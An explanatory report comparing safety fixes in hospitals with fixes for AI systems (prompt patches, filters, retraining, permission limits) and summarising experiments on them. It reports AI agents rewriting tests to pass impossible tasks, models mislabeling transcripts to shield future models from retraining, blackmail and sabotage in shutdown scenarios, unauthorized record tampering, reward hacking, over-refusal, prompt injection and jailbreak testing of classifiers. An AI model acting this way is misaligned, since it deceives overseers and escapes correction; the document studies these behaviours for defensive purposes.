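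These rates are based on small counts. VA Research Currents, the department's research news service, reports 24 suicides before the checklist and five after it. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the drop. A rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 54% to 93%, so the true effect could be much smaller than 82% and still be large.

An earlier analysis, from 2012, found that the rate fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety. Its starting rate is well below the later study's 4.2, although the two periods must overlap heavily. A different way of counting admissions could explain the gap. Both studies found that the rate fell by about two-thirds or more.

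Suicides on psychiatric wards might have become rarer even without the VA's fixes. The Patient Safety Solutions newsletter *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the 2012 study found a 62% reduction in the VA and estimated a 21% reduction in other hospitals. If that estimate is right, a general trend explains only a small part of the VA's improvement. But the VA could have made other changes in the same years, such as watching patients more closely, and no hospitals were randomly assigned to delay the fixes.

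### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Strong fixes can also cause harm, as one did in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. Strom and Schinnar's team added a block to the hospitals' prescribing software (*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011).

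The software displayed a pop-up message that it would not process the order. The researchers call this a "nearly" hard stop because a clinician could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The team randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the block and 986 to the usual phone call from a pharmacist.

The desired response to the alert was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the first group responded that way to 57% of their 194 alerts. In the second group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder within ten minutes on 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar say that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The reordering rate was 43% with the block, about half the 86.5% rate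 without it.

That is a large effect for a software change, though much smaller than the 95% assumed for the lock in the pump example. The effect declined steadily after the first three months, as the benefits of training tend to, but the two groups still differed at the end.

Four of the 52 patients with alerts in the first group did not get drugs they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused.

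The ethics board nevertheless considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial. It had at first questioned whether withholding the block from half the clinicians was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work. A hospital that installed the block everywhere without a trial might never have connected the delays with it.

The trial doesn't establish whether the block did more good than harm, because the team measured prescribing and did not count how many patients bled. Strom and Schinnar say that, to find out, someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs.

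This trade-off was smaller in the psychiatric wards. A patient gains nothing from a fixture that could be used for hanging, so a hospital can remove it from every room. But some patients urgently need an antibiotic that is dangerous for most people on warfarin, and the software couldn't identify those patients. A hard stop is safest when the action it blocks is almost never right. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is computerized physician order entry, the trial's type of software), Strom recommends using such blocks "extremely judiciously". As a suitable case, he gives a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

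Other drastic controls also have uncertain benefits. Dyreborg and colleagues classify "supermax" prisons, which isolate prisoners, as an engineering control meant to protect guards. The study they reviewed had mixed results, and its researchers did not think the evidence justified such an extreme measure.

### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist is the best-known intermediate fix in medicine, and research on it shows how much results can change between a first study and routine use. The World Health Organization introduced a 19-point version in 2009. The surgical team is supposed to stop at set moments and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation.

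In the first international study of the checklist, by Haynes and colleagues, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals began using it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions notes that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item, and describes a debate over whether the checklist itself or an accompanying change in culture was responsible.

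Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, and NEJM Journal Watch reports no difference in deaths after adjustment for patients' risks.

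Ontario's study was large enough to detect a benefit like the one in the first study. A one-third reduction would have lowered the complication rate to about 2.6%. With this many operations, a reduction of at most about 5% of the original rate could have gone undetected by chance. So either the checklist had little effect in Ontario, or something about the measurements concealed its effect.

One possible explanation is that staff did not fully use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported near-total compliance, but the safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted this in an editorial published with the study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers his remarks. Staff can tick every box without pausing to talk, particularly if a rule requires them to submit the form. If Leape is right, the study mostly tested whether hospitals report using a checklist, rather than whether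 checklists work.

Ontario's hospitals also had a low death rate before the checklist (0.71%), slightly below the rate the international hospitals reached after adopting it. Some of the errors that a checklist catches may already have been rare there. Three months is a short time for a surgical team to change its habits, so the study can't rule out a benefit that took a year to appear.

The contrast with the VA's psychiatric wards supports the reasoning behind the hierarchy. Both programs used a checklist, but the VA's led to lasting physical changes, while the surgical one needed a team's full attention at every operation. However, the programs addressed different dangers in different hospitals, so other differences could also explain the results.

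### Where the study designs agree and clash

Several kinds of studies found large reductions in harm when organizations removed a hazard or took away the old equipment, as with the needle devices, the logging machines and the psychiatric wards. Estimates for weaker fixes vary much more, from the Swedish safety campaign, which may have backfired, to the Norwegian rule on eye protection.

Randomized trials have found smaller benefits than other studies. In before-and-after comparisons where managers replaced ordinary needles, injuries fell by 51% and 80%, but the randomized trial of safety needles found a statistically uncertain 28% reduction. Similarly, workplace inspections reduced injuries by about 5% in studies without randomization and by 1% in the only randomized trial. Simple before-and-after studies probably exaggerate the effects of both strong and weak fixes. If they exaggerate them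 about equally, the ranking of strong fixes above weak ones could be right even though the published effects are too large.

The hospital studies also measured different outcomes. The antibiotic trial had the most rigorous design, but its main outcome was a prescription. The ward program counted deaths but had no randomized control group. Because randomized trials provide almost no evidence about harm to patients, anyone assessing harm has to rely largely on comparisons that other changes could have distorted.

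Researchers can't easily run one study that avoids both problems, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a trial randomly assigned hospitals to a strong or a weak fix for the same hazard, and the strong fix truly led to half as many accidents as the weak one. The trial would need about 75 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if accident rates varied between hospitals. The VA's psychiatric wards recorded 29 suicides nationwide in 16 years.

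## How AI fixes compare in principle

Developers choosing a fix after an AI incident seldom have good data on outcomes, so they often have to judge each fix by how it works. The VA's test is how much a fix relies on people remembering to do the right thing. For AI, the test also has to include how much the fix relies on the model's behavior. By that standard, fixes that limit what an AI system can do rank above fixes that change what it tends to do.

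### How each fix works

A prompt patch may change only a sentence, and the model receives the new version at the start of every later conversation. Restoring an old prompt is as quick as patching one. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) examines leaked copies from before and after one such patch. The older prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the prompt late on the same Sunday that it concluded an update had made ChatGPT too eager to please.

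A model may not follow a new instruction in its prompt, because the user's messages and any documents it reads also influence its answers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) describes a trade-off between rules in the prompt, which are flexible but followed inconsistently, and rules built in through training. Models follow the trained rules more consistently, but these are harder to adjust once the model is in use.

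Retraining often uses reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, the developer gives the model prompts, scores its answers and updates it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Low-scoring answers become less likely, but the model usually keeps the ability to produce them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that even "unlearning", which aims to remove harmful capabilities, mostly suppresses them. Attackers can bring them back with prompts or further training.

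Retraining can take days or weeks, and it can cause unintended changes in behavior. OpenAI believes that several changes in its faulty update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

A rollback needs no new training. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Users lose whatever the newer version did better, and a rollback doesn't fix a fault that the older version also has.

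The simplest filter is a block list. A developer can add a phrase to it in minutes, but users can get around it by rewording their requests. A trained classifier recognizes more variations but takes longer to build. It also needs a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more harmful text but also more legitimate text.

A permission limit can be as simple as a read-only account. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends one for a shopping assistant that only needs to look up products. Changing an account's rights may take minutes, while building a new check into an old payment system could take weeks.

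An agent can still cause harm without exceeding its permissions. If it is allowed to read private files and send email, for example, it can leak the files. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu (2026) propose enforceable rules for sequences of actions and flows of data. Developers would label each tool by its capabilities, confidentiality and level of trust, and software could then block forbidden combinations.

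Removing a feature eliminates the dangerous function. OWASP describes an email assistant that only has to summarize messages but uses a plugin that can also send them. A malicious incoming email could trick the model into forwarding private information. Replacing the plugin with one that can only read mail removes that route. The removal has to be complete. OWASP warns that an agent may still have access to a plugin that developers tried and abandoned.

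The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer who already has the necessary switches and earlier versions ready.

| Fix | Closest counterpart | Time to deploy and undo | Failure it leaves | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Written instruction | Minutes to hours; equally quick to undo | The model does not follow the instruction | Many test chats, then monitoring |
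| Filter | Second person checking | Minutes for a block list, days or more for a classifier; quick to switch off | Missed harm and blocked legitimate use | Test on both harmful and harmless examples |
| Retraining | Staff training | Days to weeks; undone by a rollback | The ability remains, and other behavior may change | Broad tests, including behavior unrelated to the incident |
| Rollback | Substitution | Hours to a day; about the same to undo | Faults of the older version | Repeat the failing cases and review the older version's record |
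| Permission limit | Forcing function | Minutes to weeks; often quick to undo | Harm within the permitted actions, or a wrong setting | Attempt the forbidden action from the system's own account |
| Removal of a feature | Elimination | Minutes if a switch exists; quick to restore | The same harm by another route, and lost usefulness | Confirm that no other tool offers the function |

A permission limit takes much less work to check than a patch to a chatbot's behavior. To be 95% confident that a patched chatbot misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of chats, a developer needs about 1,000 randomly chosen test chats without a single failure, because a chatbot that misbehaved in 0.3% of chats would pass all 1,000 only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 chats. The result applies only to chats like those in the test. OpenAI's evaluations generally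 looked good before its faulty update, but none of its deployment tests specifically tracked flattery. To check a permission limit, an engineer can try the forbidden command and confirm that the system refuses it, and the system will keep refusing it unless someone changes the settings.

### Counting the model's behavior

A prompt patch resembles a written instruction, which the VA's list puts in the weaker tier. The patch works only if the model follows it in each conversation, just as a memo works only if a nurse follows it.

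Retraining a model resembles training staff, because it changes usual behavior without removing the ability to do the wrong thing. Its advantages are that it reaches every copy of the model at once, whereas new staff may have missed the training, and that its effect does not fade with time, although a later update can weaken it.

A filter doesn't depend on the model behaving correctly, but it does have to detect the problem. The VA distinguishes a double check from true redundancy, and the same distinction applies to filters. A filter built on the same model as the chatbot may miss the same problems, while one that works differently is closer to true redundancy, like a second nurse calculating the dose independently.

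A permission limit resembles a forcing function because it holds even when the model makes mistakes. People still have to set it correctly and resist loosening it when it gets in the way. OWASP also recommends having a person approve high-impact actions, but that control depends on how carefully the person reviews each request.

Security specialists rank fixes in a similar order for prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends focusing on safeguards that constrain the system's actions and don't use a language model, and warns that some risk will remain. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's August 2026 guidance tells developers to assume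 that attacks will eventually get past the model's instructions.

The comparison with hospital staff has limits because some users of AI systems attack the safeguards deliberately, whereas nurses may bypass a safety rule to save time. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A prompt patch that works in nearly all ordinary chats can fail far more often when people search for its gaps.

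Copies of a model also make the same mistakes, so a badly worded prompt patch can affect every conversation within minutes, whereas some nurses will question a badly worded memo. But a developer can test a patch on thousands of simulated chats before any customer sees it, which a hospital can't do with a memo. A weak AI fix can therefore have better evidence behind it than a weak hospital fix, at least for ordinary use.

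Permission limits also do little when words alone cause the harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, an outside system has no command to refuse. The developer has to rely on filters, prompts and retraining, or stop offering the chatbot for medical questions.

### Hierarchies for software and AI

The VA's intermediate category "software enhancements or modifications" is too broad for AI, because prompt patches, filters and permission limits are all software changes.

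As a junior developer, Wayne typed a command into the wrong window and deleted a company's live database. In *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, he uses the industrial hierarchy to compare ways of preventing this. A policy that junior staff should not connect to the live system is an administrative control. Withholding the access keys they would need is an engineering control. Connecting them to a read-only copy is substitution, because a deletion command would do nothing there.

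Even two confirmation boxes can differ in strength. A developer who has to type "y" every day will do it out of habit. If the box requires the name of the database instead, a developer who is used to typing "local" will type that on the live system too, and the command will fail. It is useful to judge any software fix by what happens when a person or the model attempts the wrong action anyway.

Wayne also argues that engineering controls are easier to add in software than in a factory, because developers build every interface themselves. One of his employers preferred to release new versions outside busy hours, so his team blocked the release script from running at peak times (with an override). If he is right, AI developers have less excuse than hospitals for relying on reminders. He adds that strict access rules may slow down an engineer trying to fix an outage.

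Ziosi and colleagues base a hierarchy of measures for advanced AI on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. Like the machinery standard ISO 12100, the guide puts safe design first. They rank AI measures by where they act, starting with the training data, then the model, then the surrounding system, and finally users, regulators and other organizations. This ranking puts retraining above filters, on the principle that safety built into a product is likely to last, while even a good guard can fail.

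The principle suits machines better than language models, because removing a blade eliminates the hazard, whereas retraining a model usually only makes the bad behavior rarer. Ziosi and colleagues list the durability of model-level fixes as an open problem. If fixes were ranked by how little they rely on the model's behavior, a permission limit would rank above retraining, even though the limit is outside the model. Ziosi and colleagues' order, which puts changes to the model above controls outside it, makes more sense when the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone running a copy can leave out a filter.

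Changing the training data comes closer to elimination. Ziosi and colleagues cite early evidence that filtering can robustly keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is a slow response to an incident because the developer generally has to train a new model.

Other schemes don't rank measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts them by type, much as Liberati and colleagues prefer for hospitals. It groups model alignment with content controls, and staged deployment with incident response. A developer could use it to notice a missing kind of safeguard, but would need another basis for choosing between a filter and retraining.

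### A chatbot that gives refunds

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 1,000,000 chats a month, and in 1% of them it issues a refund that the shop's rules forbid. That makes 10,000 unauthorized refunds a month.

A prompt patch that cuts the rate to 0.3% leaves 3,000. A filter that catches 90% of the original 10,000 leaves 1,000. With both in place, the result depends on how many of the remaining 3,000 the filter catches:

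refunds left = chats × rate after the patch × (1 − share the filter catches)

If the filter's misses are independent of the patch's, the filter still catches 90%, and 300 refunds are left. But the refunds that get past the patch are probably the harder cases, such as a customer telling a long and convincing lie, which may also fool the filter.

| Fix | Unauthorized refunds left |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
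| Prompt patch | 3,000 |
| Filter | 1,000 |
| Both, with independent misses | 300 |
| Both, if the filter catches only 80% of what gets past the patch | 600 |
| Both, if everything the filter misses also gets past the patch | 1,000 |
| Refund system that enforces the rules it can check | 500 |
| No power to issue refunds | 0 |

In the worst combined case, the patch blocks none of the unauthorized refunds that the filter misses. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would expect 300 unauthorized refunds but get 1,000.

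The assumed 0.3% is also optimistic. *SafePro* (2026) found that safety instructions reduced AI agents' unsafe actions by only 5–10%. The rate could also rise, because customers can share tricks. If 1% of the month's chats used a wording that always defeated the patch, those chats alone would produce 10,000 unauthorized refunds.

Once the shop removes the chatbot's ability to issue refunds, no customer message can make the chatbot issue one. It can still promise refunds, which may lead to disputes or to refunds the shop feels obliged to pay. The shop also loses a useful service. If the chatbot had been handling 50,000 legitimate refunds a month and each takes an employee six minutes, staff have 5,000 more hours of work a month. If they approve whatever the chatbot has promised, customers will again receive unauthorized refunds.

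A permission limit may be a better compromise. The refund system could check that the order exists, that the customer is within the return period and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 unauthorized refunds break one of these rules. The limit would block those and still let the chatbot handle legitimate requests. It would miss the other 500, which depend on facts that aren't in any database, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged. A prompt patch is still useful for these, and if it works as well on them as it does elsewhere, it would reduce the 500 to 150.

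### Quick fixes first

In 2026, Microsoft described a three-stage practice for AI incidents. In the first hour, responders block known harmful inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated analysis to find related cases, possibly thousands, and extend the protection. They then fix the problem at its source by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the wider system.

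The case for this order is that harmful outputs can accumulate quickly, and a team may never trace them to one defect, because training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's words can all contribute. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* therefore calls for at least one containment action that staff can take within 60 minutes without knowing the root cause.

In the refund example, if engineers need 30 days to build the new checks into the refund system, 10,000 unauthorized refunds would go out in the meantime. Patching the prompt after one hour and adding a filter after one day would reduce that to about 400 if the two fixes' misses are independent, or to roughly 1,000 if they overlap completely. Either way, the weak fixes would prevent about nine-tenths of the losses before the stronger one is ready.

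But the first fix can be strong. The shop could switch off refunds in the same hour and accept a month of extra work for its staff. Microsoft's own examples of containment include disabling a feature. A hospital may wait months for new pumps, but an AI developer's strongest fix is sometimes also its fastest. The staged approach supports starting with fixes that are quick and easy to reverse, whether they are strong or weak.

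Containment can also go too far. Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that organizations that can't see what went wrong may shut down a whole system unnecessarily. It recommends acting on the smallest possible part, for example by switching to another version of the model or cutting an agent's access to one outside service.

The other danger is that the quick fix becomes permanent. Microsoft calls block lists "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. It asks teams to define in advance when each stage begins and ends, and to monitor the system for a period after each one, since one successful test proves little about a model whose answers vary. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 chats would appear in the shop's chatbot only about once every three days, so a first day without a failure would be weak evidence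 that the fix had worked.

The fixes in Microsoft's last stage are not always strong by the VA's standard, because classifier updates and model adjustments still depend on a model behaving well. Of the changes Microsoft lists for this stage, only "systemic changes" is clearly broad enough to include a permission limit.

### The order in European law

The EU's AI Act turns a similar ranking into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some AI used in hiring. European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text. Under Article 9(5), providers must ensure the following:

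1. They eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, they adopt mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate.
3. They give the organizations that deploy the system the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The second measure applies only to risks that providers can't eliminate, which implies that the first takes priority, though the article contains no explicit ranking. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, which is sensible for software whose failures vary from one attempt to the next.

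These rules do not apply yet. They take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set this new schedule. In its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas considers the new schedule the most important practical change for high-risk systems.

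The shop's refund chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 9 doesn't specify whether a system prompt is part of "design and development" or a later control measure. A provider could argue that rewording the prompt satisfies the first step, but the phrase "as far as technically feasible" would make that harder to defend if the provider could easily have removed the dangerous function.

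## Experiments that test fixes for AI models

Researchers test a fix for an AI model by running the same task many times, with and without the fix, and counting the failures. The fairest comparisons try several fixes on the same failure. Their results only partly match a ranking that places fixes higher the less they rely on the model's behavior.

### Cheating on programming tests

Automated tests check code by running it and comparing the results with the expected ones. An AI agent that can't get its code to pass may cheat, for example by rewriting the test. To measure how often this happens, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A test might expect the answer 5 where the instructions require 4. The researchers told the agents that the instructions took priority, so an agent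 could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 92% of 103 short puzzles when the prompt told it to pass the tests without changing them. It cheated on 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The stricter prompt also reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable puzzles.

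The researchers also used 349 larger tasks, which involve changes to real software projects. Here they tried other fixes as well.

| Fix on the larger tasks | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% | Not reported for these tasks |
| Option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Small loss |
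| Read-only tests | Prevents changes to the tests, but not other ways of cheating | Better than with hidden tests |
| Hidden tests | Falls to nearly zero | Clear loss |

The strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but prevented less than a fifth of it on the larger tasks. A developer who had tried the prompt only on the puzzles would have overestimated how well it worked on the larger tasks.

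Hiding the tests, the fix closest to elimination, worked best. It also made the agents worse at legitimate work, probably because agents, like programmers, use tests to find their own mistakes. Making the tests read-only, a permission limit, helped more with some models than others. Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that gives the expected answer only in the tested cases.

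The option to stop would rank low in a hierarchy of corrective actions because it depends entirely on the model choosing to use it, yet it cut GPT-5's cheating by five-sixths. Without it, the agents kept receiving reports of failed tests and had no approved way to give up. A hospital might get a similar benefit from letting a nurse halt a procedure without penalty, though the result for Claude Opus 4.1 suggests that not everyone would use the option.

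Zhong and colleagues also had AI models check records of the agents' work for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the larger tasks, where some agents gave plausible excuses for their code. If the best monitor caught 65% of GPT-5's cheating, about 19% of the impossible tasks would end in undetected cheating, twice as many as with the option to stop.

### When a stricter prompt backfires

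A prompt patch can also replace one failure with another. Developers often use one AI model to grade the behavior of others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that some models give false grades when they object to how developers will use them.

The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with a surveillance system. They asked other models to label whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the prompt, they also told the models that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behavior in future models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In one case, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant" and then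 objected to the effect on future models.

| Change to the prompt | Wrong labels from Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Remove the sentence about training | 27.8% |
| Define compliance more strictly | 6.7% |
| Allow the model to decline | 4.4% |

The two lowest rates are less impressive than they look because both changes mainly replaced wrong labels with missing ones. With the stricter definition, 75.6% of the responses contained no valid label, mostly because the model refused to give one. About 18% were correct, compared with at most 14% before the change. With the option to decline, none of the Claude models gave a correct label.

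This is still an improvement, because a developer can see that a label is missing but may not notice that one is wrong. But counting only wrong labels would greatly overstate the improvement. The stricter definition worked much better on Claude Opus 4.8, which went from 74.4% wrong to 92.2% correct.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a corrective prompt that made the original failure more common. The study tested whether models accurately report what a document claims, even when they disagree with it. On one category of sensitive content, Google's Gemma-3 12B did so 86.9% of the time, often by restating the claim and adding a separate disclaimer. When the researchers told it to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", the disclaimers disappeared and accuracy fell to 60.6%. The instruction had evidently removed the model's way of disagreeing without misreporting the document.

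*Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended habits that models pick up from their training data, repeated its tests with the full system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which are long and detailed. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

### Training a behavior out

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behavior out of Claude. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it took the harmful action in 22% of runs.

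They first tried the obvious approach of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do harm in very similar scenarios. The rate fell only to 15%.

| Training material | Harmful actions afterward |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Examples of refusing | 15% |
| Examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
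| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last set is the most informative because it differs so much from the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the model can only give advice. This set matched the largest set of near-copies of the test while using about 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training.

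Retraining therefore varies in effectiveness as much as staff training does. Five versions of "retraining" left rates between about 1% and 19%, and a reader could not have told from an incident report entry which version was used.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause before choosing a fix. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, the behavior had spread from unrelated training, or safety training had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, since nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted through software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

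### Whether the gains carry over

Training on near-copies of the test mostly made the problem harder to detect, because it lowered the rate of bad behavior on the test but not on a separate, broader set of automated checks. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the revised training. The model trained on advice did better than Claude Sonnet 4 on both the original scenarios and an older version of the broader checks.

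Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original scenarios. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, none of the newer Claude models secretly sabotaged a fictional research project they had reason to object to, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs. But Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the project without permission in 13 of 20 runs, although it told the team. It also tampered with company records in 8 of 20 runs of a fraud scenario. Before the prompt changes, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 mislabeled between 62% and 83% of the transcripts they graded, although they too had received the improved training. The revised training seems to have carried over to some new situations and not to others, roughly as one would expect of a fix that changes tendencies.

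There is less evidence about whether the gains survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning after teaching it Anthropic's principles, and it kept its advantage over a model that had not been taught them. This was an easy test, because the later training also aimed to make the model harmless.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They used circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic. They then trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the topic, and the protection quickly wore off. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken a safeguard without meaning to, much as a hospital can lose the benefit of a training course when it reorganizes a ward.

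### Side effects of retraining

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), which studied ways to keep models safe while customizing them, found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests. Correcting this fault can make models less safe again. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested ways to stop four older Llama models from refusing innocent questions that contained alarming words. Rewording the questions, or reducing the model's attention to those words, often worked very well, but it also made the models comply with more unsafe requests. The newest of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, had the best balance between answering innocent questions and refusing unsafe requests.

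Developers can also change what a model learns during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by unintended means. Qwen3-4B, a small model, learned to overwrite programming tests in one setting and to flatter users in medical conversations in the other. The researchers tried penalizing the behavior when a monitor detected it, as well as "inoculation prompting". As Anthropic describes that technique, developers add a request for the bad behavior to training prompts and leave it out when the model is in use. They hope the model learns to cheat when asked rather than as a general habit.

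The best of these fixes performed about as well as training in a setting where the model could not cheat, and cheating did not increase significantly. This is encouraging for developers who can't remove every opportunity to cheat from their training tasks. However, penalties depend on detecting the cheating, and the monitors in the programming study missed at least a third of it on the larger tasks.

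### Filters for dangerous questions

Unusually good data exist on both the benefits and drawbacks of Anthropic's filters for information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier to screen users' messages and another to screen the model's answers. These filters refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

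In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in stages and paid testers to break each version. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single approach got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Real queries refused | Computing overhead, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
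| Separate filters for questions and answers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version of the system starts with a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses the numbers inside the model as it writes its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores. In tests on roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, a good probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks. Adding the classifier reduced that further.

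Pairing a probe with a classifier shows the difference between redundancy and a double check. Two classifiers that both read the text tended to miss the same attacks, so combining them helped only modestly. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with a classifier's, and that combination did much better, even though the probe took almost no compute to run.

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. If the older system in the table added about as much overhead as the first published version, the final one adds less than 1%. The new design's effect on wrongly refused requests is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.050% with the original 0.38%, but the table shows that their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new design. Some of the refused queries may also have deserved refusal.

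The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the final version is harder to break. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this good would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed both the testers' rewards and the protected model during the work, which makes the comparison less certain. Still, no tester found a single approach that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version.

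A refusal rate of 0.050% means that ordinary users have one query in 2,000 refused. The rate is low partly because few legitimate users ask about weapons. A filter for a vaguer fault, such as flattery or bad medical advice, would have to judge far more borderline cases, and these results are weak evidence of how it would perform.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge, rather than teaching them not to reveal it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword list flagged possible documents, and in one version a classifier then selected which of these to remove. In a stricter version, they removed every flagged document,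 about 8% of the main collection. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

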